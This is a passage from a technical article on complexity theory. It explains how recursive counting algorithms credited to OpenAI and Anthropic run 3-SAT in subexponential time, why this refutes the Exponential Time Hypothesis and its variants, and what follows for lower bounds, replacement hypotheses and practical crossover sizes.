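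The $\sqrt2$ comes from counting *partitions*, the ways to write a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers in any order. The number 4, for example, has five: $4$, $3+1$, $2+2$, $2+1+1$ and $1+1+1+1$. The number of partitions of $h$ grows roughly like $2^{a\sqrt h}$ for a constant $a \approx 3.7$. The construction picks an $h$ with at least $2^\lambda$ partitions, so that $\lambda \approx a\sqrt h$. The pieces have an index $i$ between $-2h$ and $2h$, and piece $i$ needs about as many bits as it takes to number the partitions of $2h+i$ in one direction and of $2h-i$ in the other. The total is

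$$a\sqrt{2h+i}+a\sqrt{2h-i} \;\le\; 2a\sqrt{2h} \;\approx\; 2\sqrt2\,\lambda.$$

The algorithm then collects the $g$ merged nodes into $K$ larger groups and solves the resulting clique sum with the method from the level below. This turns a method for $K$ nodes into a method for $g^2$ nodes, where $g$ is a multiple of $K$.

In an idealized version with $g = K$, each level squares the number of nodes and divides $e$ by $\sqrt2$. Start with two nodes. After $\ell$ levels there are $K = 2^{2^\ell}$ nodes, so $\log_2 K = 2^\ell$, and $e$ has fallen by a factor of

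$$(\sqrt2)^\ell = \sqrt{2^\ell} = \sqrt{\log_2 K}.$$

Reaching $n$ nodes takes $\log_2\log_2 n$ levels. For $n = 2^{1024}$, that is ten levels, and the exponent falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$.

The real recursion is less tidy. The $g$ merged nodes don't share their bits evenly, and the groups have to be large enough to even out the differences. Majdoddin gives the rule as

$$K_{\ell+1} = (s_\ell K_\ell)^2, \qquad e_{\ell+1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+3\zeta_\ell\right)e_\ell+\frac{3}{K_\ell},$$

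where $s_\ell$ is the number of merged nodes per group and $\zeta_\ell$ is the allowance for uneven groups. Anthropic's choices are $K_0 = 2^{18}$, $s_\ell = 2^{3\ell+18}$ and $\zeta_\ell = 2^{-\ell-5}$, which give these values:

| Level | Nodes | $e$ | $e$ if each level divided it by exactly $\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2^{18}$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | $2^{72}$ | 0.400 | 0.354 |
| 2 | $2^{186}$ | 0.302 | 0.250 |
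| 3 | $2^{420}$ | 0.221 | 0.177 |
| 4 | $2^{894}$ | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| 5 | $2^{1848}$ | 0.113 | 0.088 |

Because the allowance halves at every level, its combined effect never raises $e$ by more than about 29%, and $e\sqrt{\log_2 K}$ levels off just below 5. If the allowance stayed at its initial value, each level would multiply $e$ by about 0.80 instead of 0.71, and $e$ would fall only like $(\log K)^{-0.32}$.

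For a formula with $m$ clauses, the algorithm groups the clauses into clusters and uses the highest level with at most $m^{1/9}$ nodes. Since $\log(m^{1/9})$ is a ninth of $\log m$, this restriction introduces only a constant factor in the limit. The main part of the exponent is $2ekm$, so the running time is $2^{O(km/\sqrt{\log m})}$. At $m = 2^{1024}$, however, $m^{1/9}$ is about $2^{114}$, and the actual recursion completes one level instead of ten.

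The power of $\log K$ depends only on the factor per level. If each level multiplied $e$ by $\tfrac12$ while squaring the number of nodes, $e$ would fall like $1/\log K$, without a square root. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm that works on such grids by rewriting and merging in this way can do better than $1/\log K$.

### The recursion in OpenAI's appendix

OpenAI's exponent arises differently, even in Appendix D of its paper, which does use recursion. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider treats the algorithms in the main text and Appendix D separately and attributes the main theorem's bound to the one in Appendix D. That algorithm turns the formula into a network whose edges each carry a bit. Each clause is a vertex with a table that checks whether the clause is true, and other vertices check that all occurrences of a variable have the same value. Multiplying the table entries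 and adding the products over all possible values of the bits gives the number of satisfying assignments.

According to Dias and Lima's description of the construction, a variable that occurs once needs one edge, one that occurs twice needs two, and one that occurs $d \ge 3$ times needs $2d-3$. The algorithm then divides every edge in two. In the example formula $F$, the variable $y$ occurs three times and the others twice, so the network has $2(3+2+2+2) = 18$ edges. Trying every combination of bits on the edges would take $2^{18}$ steps, compared with 16 assignments for $F$. The larger network increases the exponent by only a constant factor if the number of clauses per variable is bounded.

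Let $M$ now be the number of edges and $s = n+m$. The algorithm groups its interpolation positions into $u$ classes by how many times 2 divides each position, where $u$ is a fixed fraction of $\log_2 s$. With $u$ classes, the interpolation needs derivatives only up to order about $3M/u$. To compute them, the algorithm expands the sum in *mode variables*, each with a whole-number weight, and goes through every combination whose total weight stays within a limit.

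Counting these combinations is like counting partitions, except that each weight comes in several versions. With $v$ versions of each weight and a budget of $p$, the natural logarithm of the number of combinations is about $2\pi\sqrt{pv/6}$. For $v = 1$, this is the growth rate of ordinary partitions. Dias and Lima counted the combinations exactly in three small cases and found logarithms between 87% and 90% of this estimate.

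At a given position, there are about $6M/b$ versions of each weight and the budget is about $24Mb/u$, for a number $b$ that depends on the position. In the product, $b$ cancels:

$$2\pi\sqrt{\frac16\cdot\frac{24Mb}{u}\cdot\frac{6M}{b}} = \frac{2\pi\sqrt{24}\,M}{\sqrt u}.$$

Since $u$ is proportional to $\log s$, the exponent is on the order of $M/\sqrt{\log s}$, and the full square root appears at the first level. In each algorithm the square root comes from the growth rate of partitions, but Anthropic's algorithm gains only a factor of $\sqrt2$ from it at a time.

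The algorithm in OpenAI's appendix still needs further levels. Each combination of mode variables leaves smaller networks to evaluate, which have at most $3/32$ as many edges. If the algorithm evaluated them by trying every combination of bits, their exponent would be $3M/32$, a fixed fraction of $M$, so the total would not be subexponential. Instead, it repeats the procedure until a network has at most about $s/\sqrt{\log_2 s}$ edges. At that size, trying every combination has an exponent no larger than the order already reached.

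If $M$ is proportional to $s$, this takes about $0.15\log_2\log_2 s$ levels, plus a constant. The networks shrink so quickly that most of the exponent comes from the first level. Dias and Lima calculate that the later levels add about 15% to the exponent if each shrinks the network by exactly the guaranteed factor. In Anthropic's recursion, by contrast, leaving out a level multiplies the exponent by about $\sqrt2$.

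*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) also derives the refutation, from a general theory of such networks. It obtains a bound of the same form, $2^{O(s/\sqrt{\log_2 s})}$ for inputs of size $s$, again up to a polynomial factor.

### The main text and Appendix D compared

The two OpenAI algorithms recover the count from different information, and this accounts for the difference in their exponents.

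| | Main text | Appendix D |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm evaluates | The counting sum with altered inputs | A network of small tables |
| How it gets the derivatives | Sets of at most $q$ variables | Combinations of mode variables |
| How it recovers the count | Interpolation of the altered sum | Interpolation modulo a power of two |
| Recursion | None | Until networks have about $s/\sqrt{\log s}$ edges |
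| Exponent for all k-CNF formulas | $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$ | $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| Exponent for at most $Dn$ clauses | $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$ | $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ |

The exponents in the table leave out constant factors. Only the version with parity checks achieves the main text's exponent for all k-CNF formulas. Lance Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that the bound OpenAI proved in Lean is slightly weaker than the theorem's.

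### Where the log log n comes from

The exponent of the main text's running time has two factors of $\log\log n$, both from the derivatives. The first arises because the algorithm uses only $\log N/\log\log N$ positions instead of $\log N$, so it needs $\log\log N$ times as many derivatives at each. The second comes from selecting the $q$ variables, since choosing each one from among $N$ variables adds about $\log_2(N/q)$ to the exponent. The partition-like count in Appendix D doesn't require this selection, so the exponent there has no $\log\log n$ for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable.

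The factor reappears in the bound for all formulas because OpenAI uses the network method on formulas with up to about $n\log\log n$ clauses, and that method's exponent grows with $n+m$. Above that number of clauses, OpenAI switches to parity checks. Without the switch, the exponent for a formula with $m = n^2$ clauses would be about $n^2/\sqrt{\log n}$, far larger than the exponent for exhaustive search.

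The $\log\log n$ in Anthropic's algorithm comes from sparsification. Suppose each variable occurs in at most $\Delta$ clauses after this step. Copying the variables would multiply the exponent by a constant times $\Delta$. Anthropic's algorithm for general formulas leaves the variables uncopied and uses inclusion–exclusion over sets of failed clauses to represent the condition that no clause fails. It stops at sets of about $n/\log\Delta$ clauses and uses parity checks to cancel the contributions of assignments that make more clauses fail. According to Majdoddin, the resulting network has only $O(kn\log\Delta)$ shared bits.

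We can now choose $\varepsilon$ much more freely than in the version with copies. Set $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Sparsification then contributes $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ to the exponent, and $\Delta$ is at most $(k\sqrt{\log n})^{O(k)}$. Its logarithm is $O(k\log\log n)$ for fixed $k$ and large $n$. The recursion multiplies the number of shared bits by $e$, which is $O(1/\sqrt{\log n})$, so the total is

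$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}\cdot kn\cdot k\log\log n\right) = O\!\left(\frac{k^2n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

If $\sqrt{\log n}$ is again a million, a $\Delta$ of $10^{18}$ would make copying hopeless, but $\log_2\Delta$ is only about 60.

### Why polynomial space is enough

The running times of nested loops multiply, but their memory only adds up. Besides partial sums and products, the interpolation algorithm stores only this:

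| Loop | What the algorithm keeps in memory |
|---|---|
| Sparse formulas | The formulas along the current path of branches |
| Values and derivatives | The current position and the order of the derivative |
| Sets of variables | The current set and subset, at most $2N$ bits |
| Summaries | One value for each summary |
| Groups | One assignment of the current group, at most $2N/r$ bits |

In the 3-CNF case, a path of branches has $O(Mn)$ steps, where $M$ is again the branching threshold, and every formula on the path has polynomial size. The summaries together take up fewer than $N$ bits for large $N$. The partial sums and products have polynomial length, by the estimate for exact fractions in the previous section. So each entry is polynomial, and so is their sum.

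The recursion in Appendix D can work in the same way. It follows one combination of mode variables down to the smallest networks and adds the result to a partial sum before moving on to the next. It recomputes entries of intermediate tables when it needs them instead of storing the tables. At any time, it stores only one combination and a few partial results for each level, and there are only about $\log\log s$ levels. The calculations modulo powers of two need extra bits at each level, but the total memory is still polynomial by OpenAI's theorem.

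The algorithm can run faster if it uses more memory. Majdoddin replaces exhaustive search at the lowest level of Anthropic's recursion with fast matrix multiplication, which lowers the starting value of $e$ from 0.5 to about 0.255. This roughly halves $e$, as two levels of the recursion would. But the method builds tables with $2^{K^2\lambda/4}$ entries, so it needs almost as much memory as time.

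## Why this running time contradicts the hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi measured the difficulty of k-SAT by a single number, $s_k$. It is the infimum of the constants $c$ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{cn}$, apart from a polynomial factor:

$$s_k = \inf\{c \ge 0 : \text{some algorithm solves k-SAT in time } 2^{cn}(n+m)^{O(1)}\}.$$

Exhaustive search gives $s_k \le 1$, and $s_2 = 0$ because 2-SAT has polynomial-time algorithms. $s_k$ never decreases as $k$ grows, since every k-CNF formula is also a (k+1)-CNF formula. ETH is the statement that $s_3 > 0$.

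An infimum is a limit that the constants may approach without reaching. If there are algorithms with $c = 0.1$, $0.01$, $0.001$ and so on, then $s_3 = 0$, even if no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.

### The contradiction, step by step

The main theorem bounds the running time for 3-SAT by

$$(n+m)^a \cdot 2^{Cn\ln\ln n/\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

for some constants $a$ and $C$. To compare this with $2^{cn}$, we need an exponent that depends only on $n$.

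The first factor contains $m$, which we can bound by deleting repeated clauses and any clauses that contain both a variable and its negation, which are always true. This leaves at most $8\binom n3$ clauses with three literals, $4\binom n2$ with two and $2n$ with one. For $n \ge 2$, $n+m$ is then at most $2n^3$, so the first factor adds at most $a(1+3\log_2 n)$ to the exponent. With $a = 10$ and a million variables, that is about 608, or 0.06% of $n$.

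For the second factor, we use the fact that $\ln y < y$ for every positive $y$. Taking $y = (\ln n)^{1/4}$ gives $\ln\ln n < 4(\ln n)^{1/4}$. The whole exponent, divided by $n$, is therefore less than

$$\frac{a(1+3\log_2 n)}{n} + \frac{4C}{(\ln n)^{1/4}}.$$

Both terms tend to zero. For any $c > 0$, there is therefore an $n_0$ such that both are below $c/2$ for all $n \ge n_0$, and the algorithm takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas of that size. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than $n_0$ variables, so they add at most a constant to the running time. Hence $s_3 \le c$ for every $c > 0$, so $s_3 = 0$ and ETH is false.

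The size $n_0$ depends on $c$ and can be enormous, but ETH is a claim about growth, so this doesn't rescue it.

### One algorithm or a family of algorithms

ETH comes in three forms, which differ in what someone must produce to refute them. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) takes this distinction from Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum.

| Form | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| Original ETH | For each $c > 0$, an algorithm with running time $2^{cn}$ |
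| Uniform ETH | One algorithm with running time $2^{o(n)}$ |
| Strongly uniform ETH | One such algorithm, with a computable cutoff |

A *computable cutoff* is a function $T$ that a program can calculate, such that the exponent is at most $n/j$ whenever $n \ge T(j)$. The original form implies the second, which implies the third, so the original is the easiest to refute. A family of algorithms, one for each $\varepsilon$, is enough to show that $s_3 = 0$. Kintali's simplified proof uses such a family to refute ETH.

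Such a family does not automatically yield a single subexponential algorithm. Suppose algorithm $A_j$ solves 3-SAT in at most $K_j2^{n/j}$ steps, for $j = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. We want to use larger $j$ as $n$ grows, but we should switch to $A_j$ only when $n$ is large enough that $K_j$ no longer dominates the running time. If some program can print each $A_j$ together with its $K_j$, we can run it for $n$ steps and then use the largest $j$ it has reached for which $K_j \le 2^{n/j}$. The running time is then about $2^{2n/j}$, and $j$ grows without limit. Without such a program, there may be no way to know which algorithm to run.

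Researchers mostly relied on the original form because it gives them more freedom in proving lower bounds. As Molter points out, they can fix $c$ first and then design the reduction for that $c$. Proofs that use sparsification need this freedom because the number of clauses left after sparsification depends on $\varepsilon$.

OpenAI's theorem refutes all three forms of the hypothesis with a single algorithm. The estimate for $\ln\ln n$ also shows that, ignoring the polynomial factor in the running time, the exponent is at most $n/j$ once $\ln n \ge (4Cj)^4$.

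The cutoff has a consequence in parameterized complexity, which studies how running times depend on a number $k$ given with the input, such as the size of the clique to find. A problem is in the class FPT if some algorithm solves it in time $F(k)N^b$, where $N$ is the input length, $F$ is computable and $b$ does not depend on $k$. The class M[1] is built from satisfiability problems with very few variables for their input length. According to Molter, strongly uniform ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1]. Since the hypothesis is false, the two classes are equal.

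On an input with $k\log_2 N$ variables, padded to length $N$, exhaustive search takes $N^k$ steps, which is too many for FPT. If the number of variables is at least $T(k)$, the cutoff for $j = k$, the new algorithm's exponent is at most $\log_2 N$, so its exponential factor is at most $N$. Below the cutoff, the exponential factor depends only on $k$.

### Randomized, counting and strong versions

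Under the randomized version of ETH, 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that may make random choices and give a wrong answer with probability up to one third. This is a stronger claim than ETH because it covers more algorithms. A deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that makes no random choices, so OpenAI's algorithm refutes both hypotheses. A fast randomized algorithm would have refuted only the randomized version.

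The counting version of the hypothesis, #ETH, says that #3-SAT takes exponential time. This is a weaker claim than ETH, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. A subexponential algorithm that only decided 3-SAT would have refuted ETH but left #ETH open. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms count solutions, so they refute both.

Tell (2020) lists even stronger versions, which concern proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. To prove that a formula has a satisfying assignment, it is enough to write the assignment down. In the nondeterministic version, exponential time is necessary even if the algorithm is given a proof and only has to check it. In two further versions, the checker may also use random numbers. OpenAI's algorithm refutes all of them, because it can establish in subexponential time, without any outside help, that the number of satisfying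 assignments is zero.

Under SETH, the strong version, $s_k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. A k-CNF formula has $O(n^k)$ possible clauses, so the polynomial factor still adds only $O(\log n)$ to the exponent for each fixed $k$. The theorem therefore gives $s_k = 0$ for every $k$, and the limit is 0 instead of 1. An algorithm for $k = 3$ alone would have been enough, because we could sparsify a k-CNF formula, split its long clauses into clauses with three literals, and run the 3-SAT algorithm on the results.

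Some experts had doubted SETH. In the slides for an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Ryan Williams said SETH was false and called this view "the minority opinion". His stated doubts were about SETH, which could have been false even if ETH were true.

A related hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to Marek Cygan and others, has not been refuted. It states that CNF-SAT, with clauses of any length, has no algorithm with running time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}m^{O(1)}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI's theorem doesn't contradict this because its hidden constants depend on the clause length $k$, which here may grow with $n$. Splitting the clauses into short ones doesn't help, because that can add far more than $n$ new variables.

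### P versus NP and the rest of NP

The refutation leaves P versus NP open, because the new running time is still much closer to exhaustive search than to polynomial time. Written as a power of 2, a polynomial running time has an exponent proportional to $\log n$, while the new exponent is, up to a constant, $n$ divided by less than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, but the translation can turn an input of length $N$ into a formula with $N^2$ variables. The exponent is then about $N^2/\sqrt{\log N}$, far more than $N$. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, all of NP would become subexponential only if 3-SAT had an algorithm with running time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$. Even $2^{n^{0.01}}$ would not be enough, since a translation that produces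 $N^{100}$ variables would make the exponent $N$ again.

### Why Travelling Salesman gains nothing

In the Travelling Salesman problem, we are given $n$ cities and the distances between them, and must find the shortest tour through all of them. To express this as a formula, we can give each city a position in the tour. Each position takes about $\log_2 n$ variables, so the tour takes about $n\log_2 n$ variables.

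A more compact code for tours would not save much. Fixing the starting city leaves $(n-1)!$ possible orders, and telling them apart takes at least $\log_2((n-1)!)$ bits, or roughly $n\log_2 n - 1.44n$. For 100 cities, the minimum is 519 bits, compared with 700 for the code with positions. The formula also needs more variables to add up the distances.

As with the formulas for connected solutions, $n\log n$ variables are too many for the algorithm to beat dynamic programming, which solves the problem in roughly $2^n$ steps. The new exponent is about $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$. If $\log n$ is a million, the formula has about a million variables per city. Ignoring constants, the algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of at most about 1,000, to at least $1{,}000n$, so dynamic programming is still far faster.

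Subset Sum, which asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target, fails for a different reason. Choosing the numbers takes only $n$ variables, but a formula also has to check the addition. If the numbers have $b$ binary digits, dynamic programming solves the problem in about $2^b$ steps, so the hard cases have $b$ at least proportional to $n$. Writing out $n$ running totals with that many digits takes about $n^2$ variables. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

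The algorithm doesn't speed up factoring large numbers either, which matters because widely used cryptography depends on factoring being hard. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) notes that factoring an $n$-bit number translates into a formula with $O(n\log n)$ variables. The running time of the best classical factoring method, the number field sieve, has an exponent of about $n^{1/3}(\log n)^{2/3}$. A SAT algorithm would need an exponent of about the cube root of the number of variables to compete.

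These calculations cover only translating Travelling Salesman into k-SAT and running the algorithm on the result. Adapting the same ideas to tours directly might still give a faster algorithm.

### Which problems do gain

If a problem of size $n$ translates into a k-CNF formula with $O(n)$ variables, the new algorithm solves it in subexponential time. A typical example is Vertex Cover, the problem of finding at most $t$ nodes of a network that together touch every edge. The formula has a variable $x_v$ for each node $v$, which is true if $v$ is chosen, and a clause $x_u \lor x_v$ for each edge $uv$.

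The limit of $t$ nodes requires some arithmetic. We can add the $n$ variables in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. The sums get longer, but there are half as many at every stage, so the total number of one-bit additions is about

$$\frac n2 + 2\cdot\frac n4 + 3\cdot\frac n8 + \dots = 2n.$$

Each needs a constant number of new variables and short clauses, so the formula has $O(n)$ variables. It may have $n^2/2$ clauses for the edges, but these affect only the polynomial factor.

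The same formula works for Independent Set, which asks for a large set of nodes with no edges between them. The nodes outside a vertex cover form such a set. The formula also works for finding the largest clique, because a clique is an independent set in the network that has edges exactly where the original has none. Colouring a network with three colours takes two variables per node. ETH implied that none of these problems could have a subexponential algorithm, but all of them can now be solved in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

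The algorithm counts satisfying assignments, so it also speeds up some other counting problems. *Counting Maximal Bicliques in Large Sparse Bipartite Graphs by Degeneracy-Anchored Enumeration* (2026) covers networks whose nodes form two sides, with edges only between the sides. A biclique is a set of nodes from each side in which every node in one set is connected to every node in the other, and it is maximal if no other node can be added. Some networks with $n$ nodes have about $2^{n/2}$ maximal bicliques, so listing them takes exponential time. But apart from simple corrections for empty sets, the number of maximal bicliques equals the number of satisfying assignments of one 4-CNF formula minus that of another, each with $O(n)$ variables, so it can be computed in subexponential time.

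For formulas with $N$ variables and $O(N)$ clauses, the exponent is $O(N/\sqrt{\log N})$, so $N$ can grow faster than linearly in $n$ as long as it grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Meichanetzidis and colleagues apply this to the simulation of quantum computers. For common sets of gates, a quantum circuit with $n$ quantum bits and $G$ gates translates into a few #3-SAT problems with $O(n+G)$ variables. The standard simulation takes about $2^n\cdot G$ steps, and the new one is asymptotically faster if $G$ grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Few useful quantum algorithms have so few gates. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, has on the order of $n^2\log n$ gates in its most compact theoretical form.

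An algorithm for deciding 3-SAT would probably not have been enough for this simulation. It can be used to estimate counts with a small percentage error, but a quantum amplitude combines several counts that may almost cancel, so a small error in each count can be larger than the amplitude itself.

The Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams is also false. It concerns formulas in which the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Majdoddin shows that Anthropic's recursion, with whole numbers in its tables, counts the assignments that satisfy exactly $j$ clauses, for every $j$, in time $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$. This contradicts the hypothesis, though Majdoddin notes that either refutation of ETH was already enough to refute it.

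### A faster simulation of guessing

A nondeterministic machine may guess at every step, and it accepts an input if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. If it runs for $T$ steps, an ordinary machine can try all the sequences in time $2^{O(T)}$. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the refutation gives a better simulation on Turing machines with several tapes. According to Fortnow, the ordinary machine then needs at most $2^{h(T)}$ steps, where $h(T)$ is on the order of

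$$\frac{T\,(\log\log T)^3}{\sqrt{\log T}}.$$

The textbook translation of a $T$-step computation into a formula uses about $T\log T$ variables, which would be too many, so the result needs an argument that uses fewer.

The simulation covers every problem in NP, but it does not solve all of them in time subexponential in their natural size. The exponent in its running time depends on $T$, which includes the time spent checking the guess. If a machine guesses $n$ bits and then spends $n^2$ steps checking them, the exponent is about $n^2/\sqrt{\log n}$. This is slower than trying all the guesses, which takes $2^n$ times the checking time.

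### Lower bounds that have lost their proof

A typical proof of a lower bound from ETH reduces a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables to an instance of size $O(n)$ of another problem. A subexponential algorithm for that problem would give one for 3-SAT. Under ETH, 3-SAT has no such algorithm, so the other problem has none either.

The reduction is still correct, but the argument no longer ends in a contradiction, because 3-SAT does have a subexponential algorithm. The other problem's lower bound is therefore unproven and may be true or false.

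| Lower bound | Assumption | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Clique takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ on $n$ nodes | ETH | False |
| Clique takes time $2^{\Omega(\sqrt m)}$ on $m$ edges | ETH | False |
| No algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k)n^{o(k)}$ | ETH | Open |
| No algorithm solves planar Hamiltonian Cycle in time $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | ETH | Open |
| No algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ | SETH | Open |

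The first bound is false because the largest clique can be found through a formula with $O(n)$ variables. This makes the second bound false too. If we repeatedly remove the node with the fewest neighbours from a network with $m$ edges, each node has at most $\sqrt{2m}$ neighbours left when it is removed. The first node of a clique to be removed still has the rest of the clique among its neighbours, so we only need to search each of these neighbourhoods. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(\sqrt m)}$ steps for each.

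The obvious formula for a clique of fixed size $k$ encodes each member in $\log_2 n$ bits, so it has only $k\log_2 n$ variables. But it needs a clause with $2\log_2 n$ literals to rule out two members being a particular pair of unconnected nodes, and the theorem covers only clauses of a fixed length. If the theorem extended to clauses of any length, with a computable cutoff, the calculation for $k\log_2 N$ variables would put the clique problem in FPT. Researchers in parameterized complexity generally believe that it is not in FPT. Brunner and colleagues mention a faster algorithm for this problem by Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir (2026), but it lowers the exponent only by a constant factor.

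The planar problem is to find a closed route through all the nodes of a network drawn without crossings. Known algorithms take $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps, and a formula with as few as $n$ variables would give a much worse bound.

The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to find two vectors of zeros and ones that never have a 1 in the same position. The proof from SETH splits the $N$ variables of a formula into two halves and makes a vector for each of the $2^{N/2}$ assignments to each half. The vector has one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy the formula. With $n = 2^{N/2}$ vectors on each side, an $n^{2-\varepsilon}$-time algorithm would solve SAT in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)N}$ steps.

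This no longer contradicts anything for k-SAT, but for formulas with clauses of any length it still contradicts the hypothesis of Cygan and others, provided the running time is polynomial in the length of the vectors. That hypothesis therefore supports a version of the lower bound for long vectors. The original bound also covered vectors only slightly longer than $\log n$, but the proof for those needs sparsification, which has no suitable version for clauses of unlimited length.

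### Hypotheses that could replace ETH

Brunner and colleagues propose a return to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. To refute SH, an algorithm would have to divide the exponent by a fixed power of $L$, but the new algorithms divide it by less than a power of $\log L$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 10^{1000}$, SH rules out dividing the exponent by $10^{10}$, while the square root of the natural logarithm of $L$ is about 48.

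Brunner and colleagues also prove that SH is equivalent to *Weak ETH*, which says that, for every constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{n^{1-c}}$. A formula may be much longer than its number of variables, so the proof first sparsifies it, with $\varepsilon = n^{-\delta}$. Suppose this leaves formulas of length about $n^{1+10\delta}$, and some algorithm takes $2^{L^{0.9}}$ steps on formulas of length $L$. If $\delta = 0.01$, the number of formulas and the time for each are both 2 to the power of about $n^{0.99}$. The saving in the exponent shrinks from a factor of $L^{0.1}$ to about $n^{0.01}$, which is still enough to contradict Weak ETH.

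Most old reductions work with SH as well. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula with $s$ variables and clauses in total into an instance of size about $s^b$, SH rules out time $2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ for instances of size $N$. Brunner and colleagues give these examples, among many others:

| Problem | Size after the reduction | Ruled out by ETH | Ruled out by SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | $O(s)$ | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
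| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle | $O(s^2)$ | $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Terrain Guarding | $O(s^3)$ | $2^{o(n^{1/3})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/3-\varepsilon})}$ |
| $k \times k$ Clique | $O(s/\log s)$ | $2^{o(k\log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

The lower bound in the last row followed from ETH but does not follow from SH. In $k \times k$ Clique, the nodes form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, and the clique must contain one node from each row. Trying every choice takes about $k^k = 2^{k\log_2 k}$ steps, and ETH implied that this was essentially the best possible. An algorithm with running time $2^{O(k)}$ would give a SAT algorithm with an exponent of about $s/\log s$. SH allows this because it does not rule out reducing the exponent by a logarithmic factor.

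Stefan Szeider has therefore proposed the old lower bound for $k \times k$ Clique as a separate hypothesis. Molter explains that the new algorithms do not refute it, because the known formulas for the problem have either long clauses or too many variables. In the special case where the number of pairs of rows with a missing edge between them grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log k}$, out of about $k^2/2$ pairs, OpenAI's network method does take only $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps.

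Molter starts from FPT ≠ W[1], the statement that finding a clique of size $k$ is not in FPT. This follows from Szeider's hypothesis and assumes no particular exponent. The reductions turn a Clique instance into an instance of another problem whose parameter $p$ is at most $g(k)\log_2 n$, for some computable $g$. If an algorithm with a computable cutoff solves that problem in time $2^{o(p)}$, then Clique is in FPT by the same calculation as for M[1]. Molter recovers several old bounds with $p\log p$ in the exponent this way, but these rule out only algorithms with a computable cutoff.

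One can draw still finer distinctions by assuming that a specific logarithmic saving is impossible. Brunner and colleagues cite a family of hypotheses by Xiaoyu Li that CNF-SAT on formulas of length $L$ has no randomized algorithm with running time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$. The new algorithms refute this for $c < \tfrac12$ and leave it open for $c \ge \tfrac12$. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* likewise derives separate lower bounds from hypotheses of different strengths, so the bounds based on weaker hypotheses remain if a stronger one fails.

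As with ETH before it was refuted, the main evidence for SH is that nobody has found a fast enough algorithm. If someone found a CNF-SAT algorithm with running time $2^{O(L^{0.9})}$, Brunner and colleagues' fallback would be to conjecture that the power of $L$ cannot fall below some smaller positive number. If it could fall all the way to zero, the next question would be whether CNF-SAT has an algorithm with running time $2^{(\log L)^c}$ for some constant $c$. P = NP exactly when an exponent of $O(\log L)$ is enough.

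## The input size at which the algorithm beats exhaustive search

All of these consequences hold no matter how large $n$ must be before the new algorithm is faster than trying every assignment. An algorithm's *crossover point* against a rival is the input size from which its proved running time is lower than the rival's. The crossover point of OpenAI's algorithm against exhaustive search is so large that nobody could ever store a formula of that size.

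### With the hidden constants set to 1

The main theorem's exponent is an unstated constant times $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Setting the constant to 1 and using logarithms to base 2 shows how slowly the gain would arrive even then:

| $\log_2 n$ | $n$ | Exponent as a share of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.00 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{3010}$ | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{301{,}030}$ | 0.02 |

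To halve the share, $n$ needs more than four times as many digits.

On this reckoning the algorithm draws level with exhaustive search at 65,536 variables, but there are much stronger rivals. Majdoddin lists the best earlier running times for 3-SAT, and the same formula gives the size at which OpenAI's algorithm would pass each of them:

| Rival | Running time | Share of $n$ | Passed at about |
|---|---|---|---|
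| Counting, deterministic | $1.637^n$ | 0.711 | $n = 2^{78}$ |
| Deciding, deterministic | $1.328^n$ | 0.409 | $n = 2^{471}$ |
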